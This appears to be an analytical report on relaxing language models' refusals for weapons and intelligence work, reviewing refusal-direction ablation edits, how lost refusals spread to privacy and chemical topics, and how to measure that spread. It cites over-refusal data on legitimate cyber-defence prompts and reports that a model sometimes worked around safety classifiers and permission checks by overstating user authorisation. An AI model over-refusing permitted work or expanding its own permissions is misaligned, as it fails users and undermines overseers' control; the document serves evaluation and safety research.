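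A navy that wanted to run the model on a ship without a network connection would need the weights and the filters on board, and whoever controlled the machine could switch the filters off.

### Telling the model who is asking

An easier version of the same idea is to state in the prompt that the user has permission. Doing so halved Llama's refusals at the Swiss court, but seemed to increase refusals in a study of people defending computer networks.

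Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analysed 2,390 legitimate prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) refused 12.2% of them overall, counting vague and evasive replies as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack and 34.3% about analysing malware, but none about reading logs.

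The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which a student mentioned being on the defending team or taking part in an authorised competition, and 11.6% of prompts without such a statement. Among prompts containing words like "exploit" or "payload", the rates were 50.0% with such a statement and 28.7% without. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate claims of permission with people trying to trick them, or that the claim signalled that the request was sensitive.

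Students may have mentioned their permission mainly when they expected a refusal, so the researchers also rewrote refused prompts to remove those statements. The refusal rate on those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This supports their explanation, but the sample is small. Judging by the overall rates, only around 135 prompts stated permission, so refusals fell from about 30 to just under 20. Models also answer differently from one attempt to the next, so some of the refused prompts might have succeeded on a second try without rewriting.

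Newer models may be too quick to treat an action as authorised. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. In fewer than one in 10,000 cases during internal use, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. It was trying to finish the user's task, but a defence customer would still worry about an agent that expands its own permissions.

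Users' typed claims about who they are can't confine a relaxation for weapons or intelligence work. If the model accepts these claims, it will answer anyone who types them, but if it rejects them all, it will refuse real soldiers. The provider can check identities instead, as Anthropic does when it vets organisations, so the model doesn't need to judge whether a user is telling the truth.

### Where weapons work meets other harms

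All of these methods require someone to define where the target domain ends, which is hard for some weapons topics. Combat engineers and bombers both ask about explosives. A unit that protects troops against nerve agents needs to know how the agents work, and a cyber command needs to know how to break into networks. A customer that relaxes refusals on "weapons" without defining the term also relaxes them for much of chemical and cyber harm, but a customer that excludes those subjects will leave some of its own units with a model that refuses their questions.

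Hadetskyi and colleagues computed a separate refusal direction for each of six subjects in five models and compared the directions by cosine similarity. The directions for violence and illegal goods were very similar, at 0.94, so erasing either would leave only about a third of the other's length (√(1 − 0.94²) ≈ 0.34). The direction for cybersecurity was the most distinct, with similarities of 0.56 to 0.70 to the others, so erasing it would leave between 71% and 83% of the length of each.

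Cracken AI therefore probably chose one of the easiest targets. An edit aimed at violence, which is roughly what an army wants, would target a subject that the model represents almost the same way as a neighbouring one. The similarity is a reason to expect trouble, but it doesn't show how much, because geometry has predicted outcomes poorly in other studies and Kimi K2 wasn't one of the five models.

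Refusals about some weapons can be relaxed separately, at least in small models. *REPIT* (Siu, Henry and colleagues, 2025) suppressed refusals about weapons of mass destruction in five models with little change in their scores on other safety tests. Most armed forces would want roughly the reverse: a model that discusses rifles, mines and artillery freely but still refuses to help anyone make nerve gas. The hacking edit to Kimi K2 lowered its refusal rate on chemical and biological requests by 12 percentage points, or about six requests out of 50. If an edit for conventional weapons weakened those refusals as much or more, the gain would hardly justify it, because one competent answer about a nerve agent could do more harm than refusing hundreds of questions about mortars.

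One advantage of weapons work is that the wording of a military question often shows where it comes from. A request to plan fire support for a company attack mentions units, ranges and friendly positions, and few criminals write like that. Military language might therefore serve as the kind of surface feature that led the models of Wang, Hu and colleagues to learn a narrow rule, though an impostor could copy it.

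### Why intelligence work may be harder

There seems to be no public study of relaxing refusals only for intelligence work, so what follows is inference, mostly from the hacking results. Intelligence officers find out where people live and whom they meet, deceive them, and break into their devices. These activities fall under privacy, deception and intrusion, and the most closely related harms are stalking, fraud and ordinary hacking.

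Kimi K2 lost more refusals about privacy than about any other subject outside the target. One likely reason is that many requests to violate someone's privacy involve getting into an account or a phone, so the edit would have treated them as hacking. An intelligence service would want the model to help with both hacking and violating privacy. But it would also want the model to refuse an employee who asks for help reading a former partner's messages, and Kimi K2's result suggests that this refusal would be among the first lost.

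The privacy figure comes from one model and at most 32 requests. The public benchmarks that Hadetskyi and colleagues used have no privacy category, so they provide no second measurement. The two tests also disagreed about misinformation, where refusals fell 12 points on one and 24 on the other. The team was trying to unlock hacking and made no special effort to protect privacy. Someone building a model for intelligence work could do better by including examples of stalking requests that the model should still refuse.

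In intelligence work, the wording of a request reveals less about whether it is legitimate than it does in weapons work. "Find out where this man sleeps and who visits him" could come from a case officer or a violent ex-husband. Even within an intelligence service, the same request can be lawful or unlawful depending on the target. OpenAI and Anthropic both ruled out mass surveillance of people inside the United States, but a search method that an analyst is allowed to use on a foreign officer works just as well on an American journalist, and the prompt may not give the target's nationality. Neither editing a refusal direction nor training on examples can separate two identically worded requests unless something else in the context distinguishes them.

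Limiting a relaxation by task may be more practical than limiting it by subject. Analysts spend much of their time reading what other people wrote, and a model that translates an extremist's sermon or summarises intercepted messages gives no one new instructions for causing harm. The Swiss clerks needed this kind of help, and perhaps the analysts who use Claude Gov do too. A relaxation could cover translating and summarising but not requests to locate, deceive or hack anyone. It would serve analysts well, but officers who run agents or operations would gain very little from it.

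For those officers, a warrant, a case number or a supervisor's approval usually makes a request proper, and the service already keeps records of these. A system outside the model could check the records before passing on a request to locate someone, and could log who asked. The check would work equally well with an edited model, a helpful-only model or an ordinary one, as long as the model will answer the request. It would have to run somewhere the requesting officer can't switch it off.

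## How an unintended spread would be detected

A defence buyer can fairly easily test whether a relaxed model answers more weapons questions. Checking whether the relaxation spread to other domains takes a much larger test, because the buyer is looking for small changes in many subjects.

### Comparing a model with itself

The developer should keep a copy of the model from before its refusals were relaxed, then give both versions the same prompts on the same machines with the same settings. Comparing the relaxed model with a rival product would mix the effect of the relaxation with the effects of every other difference between the two. A buyer also needs several kinds of prompt, since a model can pass one kind of test and fail another.

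| What to compare before and after | What a change would mean |
|---|---|
| Refusals of legitimate requests in the target domain | The relaxation worked |
| Refusals of harmful requests, counted separately in every other domain | Compliance has spread |
| Answers to factual questions, some with a popular myth among the options | The model is less accurate, or less wary of falsehoods |
| Decisions on tasks that no model refuses, such as Fafuła's share bets | The model's judgement has shifted |
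| Replies to ordinary open questions, with and without the customer's standing instructions | The model's wider conduct has changed, perhaps only in a military setting |

The last comparison needs both versions because some models trained on bad data behaved well until a prompt resembled that data.

A test can detect spread only in the subjects it covers. The REPIT edit, for example, suppressed refusals about weapons of mass destruction while scores on other safety tests hardly changed. An intelligence service would therefore have to write its own test requests about stalking and blackmail, because general benchmarks contain few.

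*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) used a paired design to test a change in how operators run a model, putting the same 472 harmful requests to each model before and after the change and counting the requests whose verdict flipped. If the change had no effect, flips from safe to harmful should be about as common as flips the other way, so a clear surplus of harmful flips is evidence of a real loss of safety. The researchers also reran the unchanged models with the prompts in a different order. The net difference between two runs of the same model reached 2.75 percentage points, so a developer who skipped this step could mistake ordinary variation for spread.

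### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose that a model refused 95% of harassment requests before a relaxation and 90% after it. The number of prompts needed to detect the fall, for each version of the model, is approximately:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The value of z₁ is 1.96 if the tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm (the 5% level), and z₂ is 0.84 if the tester wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of this size (80% power). The calculation is then:

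n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430

The tester needs about 430 prompts in every domain where a five-point fall would matter. The table applies the same formula to tests of other sizes, but the formula is only approximate for the smallest ones.

| Prompts per version in one domain | Chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 90% | Fall from 95% that the test would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
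| 16 | 8% | 38 points |
| 32 | 12% | 25 points |
| 50 | 16% | 19 points |
| 100 | 27% | 12 points |
| 430 | 80% | 5 points |
| 1,060 | 99% | 3 points |

Hadetskyi and colleagues used 16 to 32 prompts for each subject outside hacking on their own test and 50 to 54 on the public benchmarks. Tests of that size can detect a large drop, such as Kimi K2's 56-point loss on privacy. They would miss a five-point drop at least five times in six, so they can't show that a subject was unaffected. Kimi K2's drop from 91% to 85% on illegal activities was a difference of three requests out of 54, which could easily be chance.

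The result for chemical and biological requests is firmer. The original model refused all 50 and the edited one refused 44, so all six flips went the same way. If flips in either direction were equally likely, all six would go the same way about 3% of the time. But with only 50 requests, the true fall in the refusal rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 24 percentage points, and a customer might accept a 5-point fall but not a 24-point one.

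The figure of 430 comes from treating the two sets of replies as unrelated samples. A paired test can need fewer prompts. About 160 would be enough if 5% of prompts flipped from refusal to compliance and none flipped back, and about 280 if 7% flipped one way and 2% the other. The saving therefore depends on how much the model's replies would vary even without the relaxation.

Testing many domains further increases the number of prompts needed. If a developer tested ten domains at the 5% level and nothing had really changed, at least one would show a significant change about 40% of the time. Tightening the level to 0.5% for each domain would fix this, but would raise the number of prompts needed from 430 to about 730.

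A finding of "no significant change" can also mislead a buyer, since a small enough test will nearly always produce that result. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used a better standard, calling a change equivalent to zero only if its 90% confidence interval lay entirely within three points of zero, so a test too small to be conclusive could not pass.

Rare failures are hard to detect even with very large tests. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a test with no harmful replies should change a tester's mind. Suppose a model gives harmful help on either one request in 1,000 or one in 2,000. Over 520 requests, the worse model would produce no harmful replies 59% of the time and the better one 77% of the time, so a clean result barely distinguishes them. At ten times those failure rates, 458 clean replies would reduce the odds that the model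 is the worse one by a factor of ten. For nerve agents, where even one failure in 1,000 could matter, a defence ministry would learn very little from a benchmark of ordinary size.

Kaur proposes a more discriminating test rather than a longer one. Suppose a skilled tester would get harmful help from a leaky model 90% of the time and from a sound one 10% of the time. A single failed attempt then cuts the odds that the model is leaky by a factor of nine, as much as about 4,400 clean replies would in the one-in-1,000 case. The percentages are illustrative, and nobody knows how often a real team would succeed against a model relaxed for weapons work.

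### Asking more than once

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small models on 876 harmful requests under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, the setting that controls how random replies are. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received different labels in different runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply's label matched the majority label 92.5% of the time.

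The study is a single-author preprint, and some of the flips come from the judge labelling the same behaviour differently. Even with temperature at zero, labels changed for 5% to 12% of requests, and for one model the judge's inconsistency accounted for at least nine of the 81 changes. A flip from refusal to partial help also counts as a change, although it may do little harm.

Larsen classed 89% of copyright requests as unstable, but none of the 15 self-harm requests. A developer who gives every domain the same number of repeats will therefore measure some domains much better than others.

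Writing more prompts gives more information than repeating the same ones, because replies to the same prompt tend to agree. If the correlation between them were 0.8, 500 replies (ten to each of 50 prompts) would carry about as much information as 61 independent ones (500 / (1 + 9 × 0.8)). Repeats are most useful for estimating how often a model complies with a particular request. A model that complies with a dangerous request one time in ten would usually pass a single test, but a user who asked ten times would have about a 65% chance of getting an answer.

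When the relaxation involves fine-tuning, the developer should also repeat the training with different random seeds, because Fraser and colleagues found a nine-point gap between two models that differed only in their seed.

### How counting goes wrong

Many studies detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), human readers identified 94 refusals among 200 replies from 32 models, and a keyword search missed 41 of them, mostly because the models had declined indirectly. If a detector missed the same share before and after an edit, a fall in the refusal rate from 95% to 90% would be measured as a fall from about 54% to 51%, and the spread would look smaller than it was.

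Phrase matching can also overcount refusals. Campbell and colleagues found that their phrase search counted more refusals than human readers did, and agreed with them on only 80% of replies. On another set of replies, Joad and colleagues found that phrase matching agreed with human labels 90.0% of the time, and a trained classifier 96.3%.

A detector's errors are manageable if they stay constant, but an edit can change how a model words its refusals, and a phrase search would then count some of them as compliance. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compared phrase matching with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, on several versions of Google's Gemma. Phrase matching gave a lower over-refusal rate than Llama Guard 3 for the base model (0.4% against 3.2%), but generally a higher rate for the fine-tuned versions. Part of any before-and-after difference could therefore come from the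 detector.

Judge models have a different weakness. FitzGerald and colleagues found that unsafe text can trigger a judge's own safety training, which leads it to count answers as refusals. In a before-and-after test, these errors would become more common as the tested model became more compliant, which would hide part of the spread. FitzGerald and colleagues prevented this by running a phrase search first, but that method counts any refusal without a stock phrase as an answer.

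*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples of models damaged by fine-tuning whose replies were too incoherent for a judge to rate reliably for safety. It also found that scores for harmfulness and for compliance could move in opposite directions, so a developer who reported only one could choose whichever made the model look safer.

The best check is for people to label a sample of replies from both versions without knowing which version each came from. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had two people do this for 587 replies. For the model with the largest effect, the estimated rise in harmful compliance fell from 18.4 points with the automated judge to 13.6 with the human labels.

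Even accurate counts can hide a large loss in one domain if the developer reports only a total. In some of the 24 models that Hadetskyi and colleagues edited, refusals of copyright requests rose, which in a total would offset a drop in refusals of more dangerous requests.

### Faults in how the model runs

Faults in the software around a model can be mistaken for effects of an edit. Fafuła found that mismatched compression had distorted his pilot and that an outdated formatting file had garbled his prompts. When asked the same question five times, the pilot models changed their bet in 45% of cases, compared with 5% to 9% in the later study, which used uncompressed files.

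The formatting file that came with the ablated Gemma wrapped the model's instructions in stray brackets and replaced the line breaks with code. The model still produced usable answers, so the fault was not obvious. Fafuła found it by comparing the exact text that reached each model, piece by piece, with the lengths in his logs. For the Qwen pair, the lengths matched in all 1,080 cases.

The way an operator runs a model can also cause a real drop in refusals. Many recent open models consist partly of small networks called experts and use only a few of them for each word. Operators can speed up such a model by using even fewer. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues did this to nine models without changing the weights. When requests told the model not to refuse, harmful compliance rose significantly in three of the nine. In Qwen1.5-MoE it rose from 46.6% to 65.0%. Accuracy on MMLU fell by less than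 two points in all three, so an operator who checked only accuracy would have seen little sign of a problem.

If a navy relaxed a model's refusals and also sped the model up to run on a ship's computer, it could blame the relaxation for safety losses caused by the speed-up. It would need to test each change separately, then test the final version on the ship's own equipment.

### A test built on military law

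Civilian safety tests usually treat help with violence as a failure, which makes them a poor guide to whether a military model respects the laws of war. *ARMOR 2025*, from researchers at Virginia Tech, tries to measure this with 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from the US Law of War manual, rules of engagement and ethics regulations. Language models from three companies drafted the questions from these texts, and people checked them.

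One question describes a target whose destruction would probably cause 15 civilian casualties. The correct answer permits the attack only if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage and the unit takes feasible precautions. One wrong answer forbids any attack that would harm civilians, and the other allows such attacks without restriction. The question can therefore detect models that are too cautious or too permissive.

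The researchers say they tested 21 models, though their results list 20. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Models did worst on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees. Few models refused any questions, and the highest refusal rate was 1.7%, or nine questions. The researchers had screened out violent wording so that refusals wouldn't just reflect keywords, which probably helps explain why the rates are much lower than on the veterans' questions. They counted any reply other than A, B or C as a refusal, so even these rates may include formatting mistakes.

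The refusal results are also inconsistent, since DeepSeek R1 refused questions in nine categories according to the text, but the results list only seven refusals for it.

*ARMOR 2025* tested each model once, as its developer supplied it, so it offers no evidence about spread. It also contains no requests to stalk someone or commit fraud, and a model that knows the proportionality rule might still help a user break it. A developer could still run the questions before and after a relaxation and record which wrong answers the model chose. A shift towards the option that allows any attack would be a warning that the relaxation had weakened the model's understanding of the law as well as its refusals. With 519 questions, this test could detect an overall fall of four or five percentage points from 95%. Within one of the 12 categories, which average 43 questions each, it could reliably detect only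 a fall of about 21 points or more.

### What outsiders can check

Companies have published before-and-after results for at least two models relaxed for this sort of work. FitzGerald and colleagues tested their military model on the veterans' questions, military knowledge, general ability and TruthfulQA, but reported only one overall refusal rate for harmful requests outside the military domain. Hadetskyi and colleagues counted Kimi K2's refusals by subject but did not measure truthfulness or behavior on tasks that don't involve refusals. Together, the two studies cover most of what a buyer would want to know, but neither covers all of that for its own model.

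Outsiders can check only part of this work. FitzGerald and colleagues released one set of 1,047 machine-written questions, which anyone can try on a public model. They keep their military knowledge tests private for national security reasons and offer an audit of the data and methods to US military personnel and civil servants, but not to academics or allied governments. Hadetskyi and colleagues promise to release their code and test data but not the edited weights. Anthropic said in its announcement of Claude Gov that the models had gone through its usual safety testing, but it gave no scores.

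Secrecy is a better reason to withhold some of these results than others. A ministry may have to classify its weapons questions and the model's answers. But off-target domains such as fraud, harassment and popular misconceptions are civilian subjects with public test questions. A developer could publish refusal rates in each domain from before and after the change without revealing what weapons information the model can provide. The developer might object that a list of weakened domains would help people misuse the model, which is a fair reason to delay publication or to show the figures only to a cleared inspector.

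Publishing individual results would help more than publishing rates. Fafuła released all 21,600 of his models' decisions, so others can redo his statistics, but they can't rerun the experiment because he didn't release the analysts' briefs. A defence supplier could similarly release its verdict on every public test prompt, so that outsiders could count for themselves how many verdicts flipped.

They would still have to trust that the supplier had tested the model it delivered. Fafuła computed a digital fingerprint of every weight file he used, and a supplier could publish fingerprints for the model it tested. An inspector with access to the classified network could then check whether the installed copy has the same fingerprints, without telling anyone what the model does.
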